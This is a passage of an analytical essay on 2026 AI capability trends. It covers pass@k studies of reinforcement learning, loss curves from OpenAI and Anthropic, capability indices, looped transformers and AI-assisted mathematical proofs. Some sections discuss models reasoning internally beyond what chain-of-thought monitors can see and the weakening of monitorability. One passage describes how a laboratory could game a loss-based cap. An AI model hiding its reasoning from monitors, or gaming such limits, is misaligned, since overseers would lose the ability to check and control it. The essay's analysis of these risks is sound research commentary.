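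### What repeated attempts reveal

A single attempt can't show whether training added an ability, because a base model that fails the first time might succeed on the fiftieth. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time, its chance of at least one success is

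1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will usually fail on the first, but it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics they used base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and they also tested programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In one comparison on AIME, the trained model was nearly 30% ahead on the first attempt but lost its lead as the number of attempts increased.

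An invented test of 100 problems shows how this can happen:

| Problems | Base model's chance per attempt | Trained model's chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of medium difficulty | 20% | 90% |
| 30 hard | 2% | 0% |
| 20 very hard | 0% | 0% |

On the first attempt, the base model solves about 11 problems and the trained model 45. With ten attempts at each problem, both solve about 50. With 256 attempts, the base model solves about 80, while the trained model still solves 50. In this pattern, which researchers call sharpening, training makes the model far more reliable on problems the base model could already solve but doesn't enable it to solve new ones. The trained model also no longer solves about 30 hard problems that the base model can, perhaps because it now nearly always uses the same methods and these don't work on them.

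Several other results fit this account. In one training run, the share of training problems that the model solved on its first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Base models could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that their trained versions could. When researchers sampled the hardest AIME problems 2,048 times, the base models produced long solutions that included reflection on earlier steps, so self-correction of the kind seen in R1-Zero may not have been new either.

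Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was high, in the range of the solutions the base model was most likely to write. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only two problems.

Distillation, in which developers fine-tune a small model on reasoning written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed clearly ahead of its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues plotted. Distillation is next-token prediction on chosen text, so in these experiments next-token prediction, but not reinforcement learning, extended the range of problems a model could solve. This leaves open whether R1's own reasoning came from its much larger base model or from the reinforcement learning it had gone through.

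### Lucky guesses

One objection is that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 0.1% of the problems on the first attempt but 64% at k = 1,024.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it did so for 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case. The researchers also found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole result, though six problems are too few to show how much it contributes on AIME.

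Xumeng Wen and colleagues pursued the objection later in 2025. They counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was right and another language model judged the reasoning to be right too. By this measure, the trained model they examined stayed ahead of its base model on AIME even at large k. Their result depends on how accurately the judging model identifies bad reasoning, but it covers far more attempts than anyone could check by hand. The evidence for sharpening is therefore stronger in programming than in competition mathematics.

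### Longer training

Another objection is that the training runs were too short. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested was trained for 832 steps of reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero was trained for 10,400, though the steps may differ in size. The researchers left open whether much more training would let a model do things its base model can't.

Longer training could do this in stages. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 0.01% of the time, so a group of 16 answers almost never includes a correct one. Training on easier problems might teach it to check its arithmetic and set up equations more reliably, which could raise its chance on the hard problem to 2%. At that rate, 28% of groups would include a correct answer, and the model could start learning from the hard problem directly.

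In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks. It solved some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt, but on some mathematics tests its advantage shrank or disappeared as the number of attempts grew. The starting model was not a pure base model, because it had already learned from R1's written reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues against Yue and colleagues, and proposes that training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum.

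These results are compatible if the outcome depends on the task and on how training proceeds. Pretraining data contains a lot of competition mathematics, so a base model may already know most of the methods it needs. It will have seen far fewer examples of an unusual logic puzzle, so reinforcement learning has more to add. Yue and colleagues attributed the limits they found to current methods. They suggested better exploration, and training in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again. They also noted that reinforcement learning had discovered new strategies in games such as Go.

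### When sharpening becomes a new ability

The dispute is partly about what it means for a solution to be "already there" in the base model. A language model gives every token some probability, so every possible proof has a probability above zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given enough attempts. They sensibly limited the number of attempts, k, to what researchers can practically run, but this makes the boundary of a model's ability depend partly on how much computing power is available.

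Small improvements in reliability can also have enormous effects on long problems. Suppose a base model gets each step of a proof right 80% of the time and the trained model 99% of the time, with independent errors:

| Steps in the proof | Base model succeeds | Trained model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 61% |
| 200 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 13% |

On a 10-step problem, a few dozen attempts would make up for the base model's lower reliability. On a 50-step problem it would need about 70,000 attempts on average, and on a 200-step problem it would need more than any laboratory could ever run. The trained model has only become better at steps the base model could already take, yet it solves problems that the base model could not solve in practice.

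Whether this change counts as a new level of cognition depends on the criterion. It doesn't require a new mechanism. Nor does it strictly extend the range of problems the model can solve, because the base model could complete the long proof if someone checked each step and let it try again. But measured by what a system can do unaided, the change is as large as any on record.

Pass@k tests on short competition problems are unlikely to reveal an effect of this kind. The evidence suggests that brief reinforcement learning on small models mostly sharpened abilities they already had, and that longer training sometimes added new ones. Neither finding settles what happened in the leading models of 2026, because their training has been far more extensive and outsiders can't sample from their base models.

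### Reasoning that is not written out

R1-Zero's written steps make its reasoning fairly easy to study, but a model can also reason inside its layers before it writes anything. Claude 3.5 Haiku did a little of this when it chose a rhyme before beginning the line. Researchers measure unwritten reasoning by making a model answer immediately and seeing how hard a problem it can still solve.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reasoned better without writing when their base models had lower perplexity, and that some architectural changes also helped. Reinforcement learning could instead make models better at controlling what appeared in their written reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between base-model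 perplexity and unwritten reasoning. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, so the correlation alone doesn't show which of these differences is responsible.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has measured a steep rise in the difficulty of problems that models can solve without writing out any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

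Both times are estimates, which can be very uncertain. In the discussion of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, one of its authors says that if Astra had also failed three imaginary sets of problems that take people 32, 64 and 128 hours, the estimate would be 60 minutes, with an interval from 11 minutes to 5.9 hours. Astra's ability is also uneven. Without written steps, it did poorly on some short number puzzles, including sudoku.

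If unwritten reasoning comes mainly from better prediction, a new level of cognition could arise in pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. It might be hard to detect, because a reasoning model's text shows only the steps it writes down. A model might write less because it does more internally or because it makes fewer mistakes. Raschka notes that Astra needs fewer tokens than its predecessor to reach the same accuracy, and thinks the most likely explanation is that more capable models get more right the first time.

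Written reasoning isn't always readable, either. When DeepSeek trained the full R1, it added a reward for staying in one language, which made the text clearer but slightly reduced performance. More generally, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening.

### Reusing layers for extra computation

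A change in architecture could also let a model do more reasoning without writing it out. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once. A looped transformer (or one with "recurrent depth") sends the result back through some of the same layers before it produces a token. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice. It does as many operations in sequence as a 44-layer model but stores the weights for only 22 layers.

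Raschka reviews experiments that suggest looping helps with reasoning more than with knowledge. In one, looping hardly changed how much information a model could memorise, but it improved results on multi-step mathematics problems. In another, a model's score on a common-sense test stopped improving after about eight loops, while its scores on school mathematics and programming benefited from more.

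In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of Astra. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (2026). Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) says that OpenAI disputes the report that a new technique may have made Astra's thoughts less transparent. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, but notes that OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

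Pachocki disclosed, in a remark Raschka quotes, that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Whatever its design, Astra can therefore do at most about twice as many operations in sequence per token as GPT-4, a model from 2023. Minutes of human work don't translate directly into layers, but a doubling of depth seems too small to explain the rise from 6 minutes to 40. Most of the improvement probably came from what the layers had learned to do, which fits OpenAI's finding about perplexity.

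Looping resembles the recurrent wiring that Barron and colleagues describe in animal brains, which they think spread because it was efficient. It is less clear how much looping saves in transformers. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka explains that each pass through a layer takes as much computation as it would in an ordinary model, so the direct saving is in memory. In the most careful comparison he describes, looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss.

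Two fixed passes are also a modest change, because an ordinary network with twice as many layers could do the same computation. A model that could loop for as long as a problem required would be a better candidate for a new mechanism. It could run a long search before writing a word, and its developers would have to examine its internal states to follow the steps.

Outside researchers can already study a small version of this. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses Ouro, which it identifies as the only open model family that reasons well and lets researchers vary the number of loops. They can give a model the same problems with different numbers of loops, without changing its weights, and see whether the extra internal computation lets it solve harder problems or only lets it write less.

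## Training loss and capability trends at the leading laboratories

Outsiders can't run the base models of the leading laboratories, so they have had little evidence of how prediction and ability improved together in the strongest systems. But on 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, and on 4 December Anthropic published a curve for its own models. Other researchers track the finished models with capability indices, which combine many benchmark scores into one number. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in early 2026, but scores on the indices did not start rising faster at the same time.

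### OpenAI's loss figures

Pachocki published the figures as part of an argument that all developers should track base-model loss. OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of text, taken from the company's own code and kept out of the training data. Pachocki also linked certain values of the loss to what the models could do. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and a Chinese report, Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), give these pairings:

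| Loss | Model or ability | Typical probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| Below 0.80 | transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity | above 45% |
| 0.76 | a run of groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | further transformative abilities, which Pachocki expects | 50% to 51% |

The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the actual next tokens. It rises by only seven percentage points from GPT-4 to the model that began to solve open problems.

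A small fall in average loss can come from a large fall on a few tokens. Suppose that the loss on 95% of the tokens in the sample is unchanged, and the whole improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 comes from the other 5%. The loss on those tokens must then fall by 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3, which multiplies their probability by 20, for example from 4% to 80%. The published average doesn't show whether OpenAI's improvement was concentrated like this or spread evenly.

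OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year. According to Huxiu, once the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in the company's internal chat. Pachocki expects something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027.

### Whether 0.76 marks a threshold

The run of solutions is the most interesting part of the post for anyone looking for a new level of cognition, because it describes a sharp break in what the models could do. But steady improvement could also produce a burst of solutions, as it produced GPT-3's jump in addition, because a problem counts as solved only when the whole proof is right.

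The loss also describes the base model, while the solutions came from finished systems. OpenAI improved its reinforcement learning over the same period, and each model in the series differs from the last in many other ways. Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes and found that those with the same loss got about the same scores, which made the loss a plausible cause of the scores. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

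OpenAI's older models show how loosely loss and ability can be connected. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Between those two models, the score on Epoch AI's capability index rose from 126 to 152. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025 whose loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5 in 2026. It scores 137, well below GPT-5.2, although GPT-4.5's base model was better at predicting text.

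A loss of 0.76 could still be a threshold if reaching it is necessary but not sufficient for research mathematics. On that view, GPT-5.2 had excellent training in reasoning but too weak a base model, and the solutions began once OpenAI combined such training with a stronger one. OpenAI could test this by giving identical post-training to saved copies of one base model at losses such as 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74, then scoring them on the same hard problems with credit for partial progress. If the scores rose gradually across all four, 0.76 would be only the point where progress became obvious to people reading the chat.

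Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's standard for a testable claim is that it specifies both the threshold and the ability in advance. Pachocki's forecast specifies the threshold, a range from 0.68 to 0.70, but not the ability. Huxiu adds that nobody knows what the new abilities will be, and that existing tests may not cover them. Almost any impressive result in that range would therefore seem to confirm the forecast.

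### The break of February 2026

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out its unreleased internal model. Before February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on the method, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

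At the new rate, a laboratory would take five or six months to get from 0.76 to the range where Pachocki expects more transformative abilities, compared with about three years at the old rate.

The old rate is an average over two different periods. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are a year apart in Epoch AI's list, and the loss fell by 0.08 between them. It then barely changed until the end of 2025, apart from GPT-4.5. The pace in 2026 is about twice the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and much of the factor of seven comes from the flat period after GPT-4.

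In *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for that flat stretch. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas together, and had a lot of unused computing power to scale up quickly afterwards. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

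The rival explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research that improves AI. Huxiu reports some evidence for this from OpenAI. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that OpenAI's agents completed alone rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. One researcher who worked on the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra said the key insight came from discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent. But these reports come from inside the company and cover only parts of the work, and they can't show how much slower the project would have gone without the agents.

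If gw is right that the loss has fallen quickly because of a backlog of ideas and spare computing power, the decline should slow in 2027 as these run out. If AI is instead doing a growing share of the research, the fast decline should continue or steepen. Neither outcome would require the models to have a new kind of cognition, because better tools of a familiar kind can also speed up research.

Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of dates. If the 2026 models lie on the curve that the earlier ones followed, OpenAI simply used more compute. If they lie well below it, the company found better methods, and the next question would be whether those methods changed how the models work.

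### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. Testing every model on the same text reduces the effect of random error on comparisons between them, because an unusually hard passage worsens all their scores. The greater risk is that one company's code is unlike most other text, so a model could become better at predicting it without becoming much better at anything else.

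The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. One criticism linked to him is that recent models have trained on more code, so their loss on code would fall faster than their general ability rises. Ivanov looked for this problem in open models, using three mixtures of recent text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. Models that predicted one mixture well generally predicted the others well, and the choice of mixture barely changed the relationship between loss and capability. This makes the objection less likely to be serious, but OpenAI may have changed its training data more abruptly than the developers of those open models.

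The tokenizer is a subtler problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, while GPT-4o used o200k, which has a larger vocabulary and so tends to split the same text into fewer tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the change. As an invented example, suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer, and a model's total loss on it is 910, or 0.91 per token. If the new tokenizer splits the passage into 950 tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the loss per token rises to 0.96. That 0.05 increase would make the model look worse by more than two years of progress at the old rate.

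Without a correction, the chart would understate the improvement between GPT-4 and the models that followed. The flat stretch would look flatter than it was, and the break in 2026 would look larger. The recent decline would hardly be affected if the models before and after February 2026 share a tokenizer.

### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's curve came with an article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to relying on it as a limit, partly because it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

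Techkoll's main evidence is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability, including scores on Epoch AI's index, while the loss hardly changed. For example, while the loss was flat, OpenAI's scores on the index rose from 128 for GPT-4o, from May 2024, to 147 for the reasoning model o3, from April 2025.

METR added Anthropic's figures to its own analysis when they came out. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different text, so the curves don't show which company has the better predictor.

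This comparison favours gw's explanation that OpenAI's break was so large partly because the company was catching up after a stall. Anthropic had not stalled, and its trend changed less sharply. But catching up doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to be falling faster. Both companies may have benefited from AI assistance, more computing power or ideas that spread between them.

### Limits based on loss

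Pachocki proposed the measure so that laboratories could agree on "common limits", defined by loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The proposal works best if dangerous abilities appear at particular values of the loss, because a limit set just above such a value would prevent them.

The results for open models count against that assumption. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted the formula

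capability = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The estimate for c, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, was 6.9 index points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over two years this adds up to about 14 points, as much as the difference between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. A model in 2028 may therefore have abilities that a model with the same loss lacks today.

Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress if the closed laboratories resemble the open ones. They might not, especially because a cap would leave reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as the main ways to improve models, and laboratories would presumably put more effort into both. A cap could still slow progress, but it could not guarantee that models never gain a particular ability.

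A laboratory could also stay above a limit by making its model look worse at prediction. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any test text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Regulators would probably notice such a crude trick, but the example shows that a high loss doesn't prove a model is weak.

### How a capability index works

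Finished models have no single measure comparable to loss, and individual benchmarks become useless once most models score near the top. A capability index gets around this by treating benchmarks like the questions in an exam. Each model has an unknown ability, each benchmark has an unknown difficulty, and the expected score is roughly

score = σ(s × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is again an S-shaped function, and s describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. The models don't need to have taken the same tests. If an old model took only easy tests and a new one only hard tests, models that took both connect them.

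With s = 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of ability raises the score to 73%, two to 88% and three to 95%. Equal steps in ability produce smaller and smaller gains in the score, and by accounting for this the index avoids the flattening that affects any single benchmark.

But the steps are equal only because the formula defines them that way. If a model improves by one unit every year, its ability rises in a straight line. If researchers instead recorded its odds of success, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, those odds would go from 1 to 2.7 to 7.4 to 20, and its progress would seem to accelerate. Both descriptions fit the same answers. The zero point and the size of a unit are also arbitrary. Epoch AI's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to them.

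A jump from 130 to 150 on Epoch AI's scale doesn't necessarily involve twice as much new thinking as one from 120 to 130. A smooth change of units can turn a straight line into a curve but can't produce a sharp corner, so a sharp corner in a trend would be better evidence of a real change than a gradual bend. The two are hard to tell apart with only a few leading models a year, and the uncertainty in the scores makes it harder, since GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133.

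Time horizons are measured in human working time, but they can still make steady progress look uneven. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates these horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task equally harder for a machine. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models that improved steadily would seem to leap ahead between 2 and 30 minutes, then slow down.

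### The break of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. It links both accelerations to the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

The dates fit only roughly. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model on Epoch AI's list, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. With scores this uncertain, the estimate could easily be off by several months, so the timing neither refutes the explanation nor confirms it.

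Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures. Three sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, an index built from a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2, was best fitted by a single straight line. On WeirdML, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions, which could explain why progress there didn't accelerate.

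If a new and general way of thinking had arrived in 2024, it would probably have shown up on WeirdML as well. The result fits better with large gains in the settings that developers trained for. But WeirdML is only one benchmark, and a model that reasons well by trial and error would benefit less when it has few attempts. Epoch AI notes that several changes happened within the same few months: models began writing out their reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning, and they used more computing power on each answer. The effects of these changes can't be separated using the trend alone.

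### Anthropic's faster trend

In November 2026 METR assessed whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. It used AECI, the company's internal version of the capability index, which includes Anthropic's unreleased models. The main result, according to Huxiu, was that Anthropic's models had improved an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the new rate as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

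METR thought AI assistance was probably an important cause, although it couldn't rule out others. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that training compute had not begun to grow faster, which removes one obvious alternative. METR also believed that factors unrelated to AI had contributed in late 2025, but the public version of its report omits them, so outsiders have to judge the explanation without some of the most relevant evidence.

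dprkay replotted the published points and found another pattern that fits them well. In this version there is a sudden jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models appear, and after it a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR had considered and rejected a jump alone, but not this combination, which is difficult to distinguish from METR's own account. Suppose that one company's models gain 29 points in a year at a constant rate, while another's jump by 5 points at once and then gain 24 over the year. After six months the first has gained 14.5 points and the second 17. The gap of 2.5 points is smaller than the uncertainty in most scores of this kind.

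If a new level of cognition came with a particular model, the index might show a jump and then continue rising at about the same rate as before. A steeper slope with no jump would suggest that developers were making improvements faster, though each one might be ordinary. dprkay suspects there was both a jump and a moderate acceleration. However, Mythos was also a larger model, and its size could explain a jump without any new mechanism.

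dprkay raises two further doubts. The error bars are so wide that the whole change could be noise that happens to match what people expected. Benchmark designers also respond to the models, writing harder tests as soon as the old ones become easy, and developers train their models with the benchmarks in mind. This could make an index tend towards straight lines whatever the models are really doing.

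nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, offers a different reading of the history by looking at each laboratory separately. The acceleration of 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models were so far ahead for a while that they determined the overall trend. Anthropic's models did not speed up then. They did so in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and caught up.

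As nostalgebraist points out, the best models aren't improving four times as fast as before 2024, which they should be if reasoning training had doubled the whole field's pace in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025. Each company sped up once. Anthropic's break might therefore be the same one that OpenAI had gone through earlier, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. People who attribute the second break to coding agents need to explain why the first was about as large, even though agents were still poor then.

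This is a good argument against counting two separate revolutions, but it doesn't rule out AI assistance. Anthropic may have gained from both its agents and reinforcement learning, and the two gains can add up to a doubling. The next year of scores should help distinguish these explanations, because AI assistance should increase as agents improve and benefit every laboratory that has good ones, whereas a late start in reinforcement learning can give Anthropic only one such boost.

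### Why loss and the indices disagree

OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend in early 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's did so at that time. If better prediction makes models more capable, one would expect at least some acceleration in these indices too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's index, the MCI.

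According to Techkoll, Kinniment, Shetty and a third METR researcher, Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December. They suggested that a model's results depend on how well its base model predicts and how well it uses additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning. The indices reflect both, because they let models write a great deal before answering, while the loss measures only prediction. overfeed.news lists a related point from Pachocki's post, that writing out a chain of thought does not lower a model's loss.

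With invented figures, the two strengths could add up like this:

| Year | Index points from better prediction | Index points from better use of output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 2025 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 2026 | 11 | 4 | 15 |

The loss would show a sharp break in 2026, while the index would show a straight line. The explanation requires that progress in using output slowed at OpenAI just as prediction improved. METR offers it as a hypothesis in a research note that has had less review than its reports.

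If prediction improved abruptly, the change should be most visible when models can't write anything before they answer. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for problems solved without written working did rise steeply with GPT-6 Astra. The estimate is very uncertain, but it seems to show the acceleration that didn't appear in the indices.

An index can therefore rise in a straight line even when models change how they reach their answers. In the invented example, the index rose 15 points in both 2025 and 2026, but the first gain came mostly from models writing longer and better reasoning, and the second mostly from models doing more reasoning inside their layers. That change is closer to a new mechanism than anything in the slope of the line.

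Conversely, a steeper line does not by itself show a new kind of cognition. A laboratory that hired twice as many good researchers might improve its models twice as fast, even if each model worked in the same way as the one before. OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves also have only one point for each model, measured after pretraining, so they can't show changes during training. Induction heads showed up as a bump within a single training run, between copies saved a short time apart. If something comparable happened in the models of 2026, the evidence would be in training records and saved copies that the laboratories have not released.

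## What mathematical discoveries and benchmark tests reveal and miss

Without access to the laboratories' training records, outsiders judge the leading models mostly by what they can do. The most impressive example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude and announced on 20 November 2026. A newly solved problem has a great advantage over a benchmark question, because its answer can't have leaked into the training data. But the proof is a single success, and it came without a record of how many attempts failed or how an older model would have done with the same help.

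### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the error in this estimate for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x. Formally, it states that the zeta function, which begins as

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

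and extends to complex numbers, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is ½.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the next day the Lean community checked that the formal statement matches the usual one, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean itself. The result is therefore secure, but these checks don't explain how the proof works or who came up with which ideas.

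The best evidence on that is Alpöge's statement, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge set the direction. He had seen two very different ideas work together in a simplified "toy setting", and he guided Claude to a real setting that resembled it. From there, he writes, Claude "began to leave me in awe".

His one detailed example involves an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which proves a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method counts points by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them, several times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, then

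N ≤ D/m

With D = 1,000 and m = 10, there can be at most 100 points. Mathematicians differentiate a polynomial to show that a zero is repeated, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation. The new proof replaces repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one mathematical setting to another. Alpöge and Claude's work on the toy setting had led them to consider such chains. Claude then suggested a chain of √X links for a sum over primes up to X, or a thousand links for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of such moments.

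Marcus (2026) concludes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have solved the problem alone, and that a general intelligence wouldn't have needed a mathematician's guidance. Alpöge's contribution was clearly large, but nobody has reported running the same model without him. Research students need guidance too, and people don't usually conclude that they aren't reasoning. Alpöge's guidance makes it harder to say how much of the achievement belongs to Claude, but it doesn't show that Claude's part was routine.

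It's also unclear whether the ideas are new. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a solution would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Alpöge's description sounds more like a new connection. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from Quanta Magazine, said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. One starting point was recent AI work, since Alpöge's timeline begins with OpenAI's 6 October announcement about a "Stepanov determinant". Marcus doubts that the result is very innovative and notes that nobody has drawn general lessons from it, while Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet.

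Mathematicians also combine known ideas, so doing this shouldn't count against a machine. It is harder to tell whether an expert would have considered this combination. Alpöge is the only expert who watched it happen, and he works for Anthropic. Other mathematicians will be able to judge better once they have readable versions of the proof.

### The VP ≠ VNP proofs

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a square of four numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20×20 square, both are sums of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, except that the determinant subtracts some of them. The minus signs allow a shortcut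 that lets a computer find the determinant with a few thousand operations. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

People seem to have had a smaller part in this case. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Claude wrote Anthropic's paper, and only AI readers judged whether its formal Lean statements matched the informal claims. Lean's mathematics library already contained a human-vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

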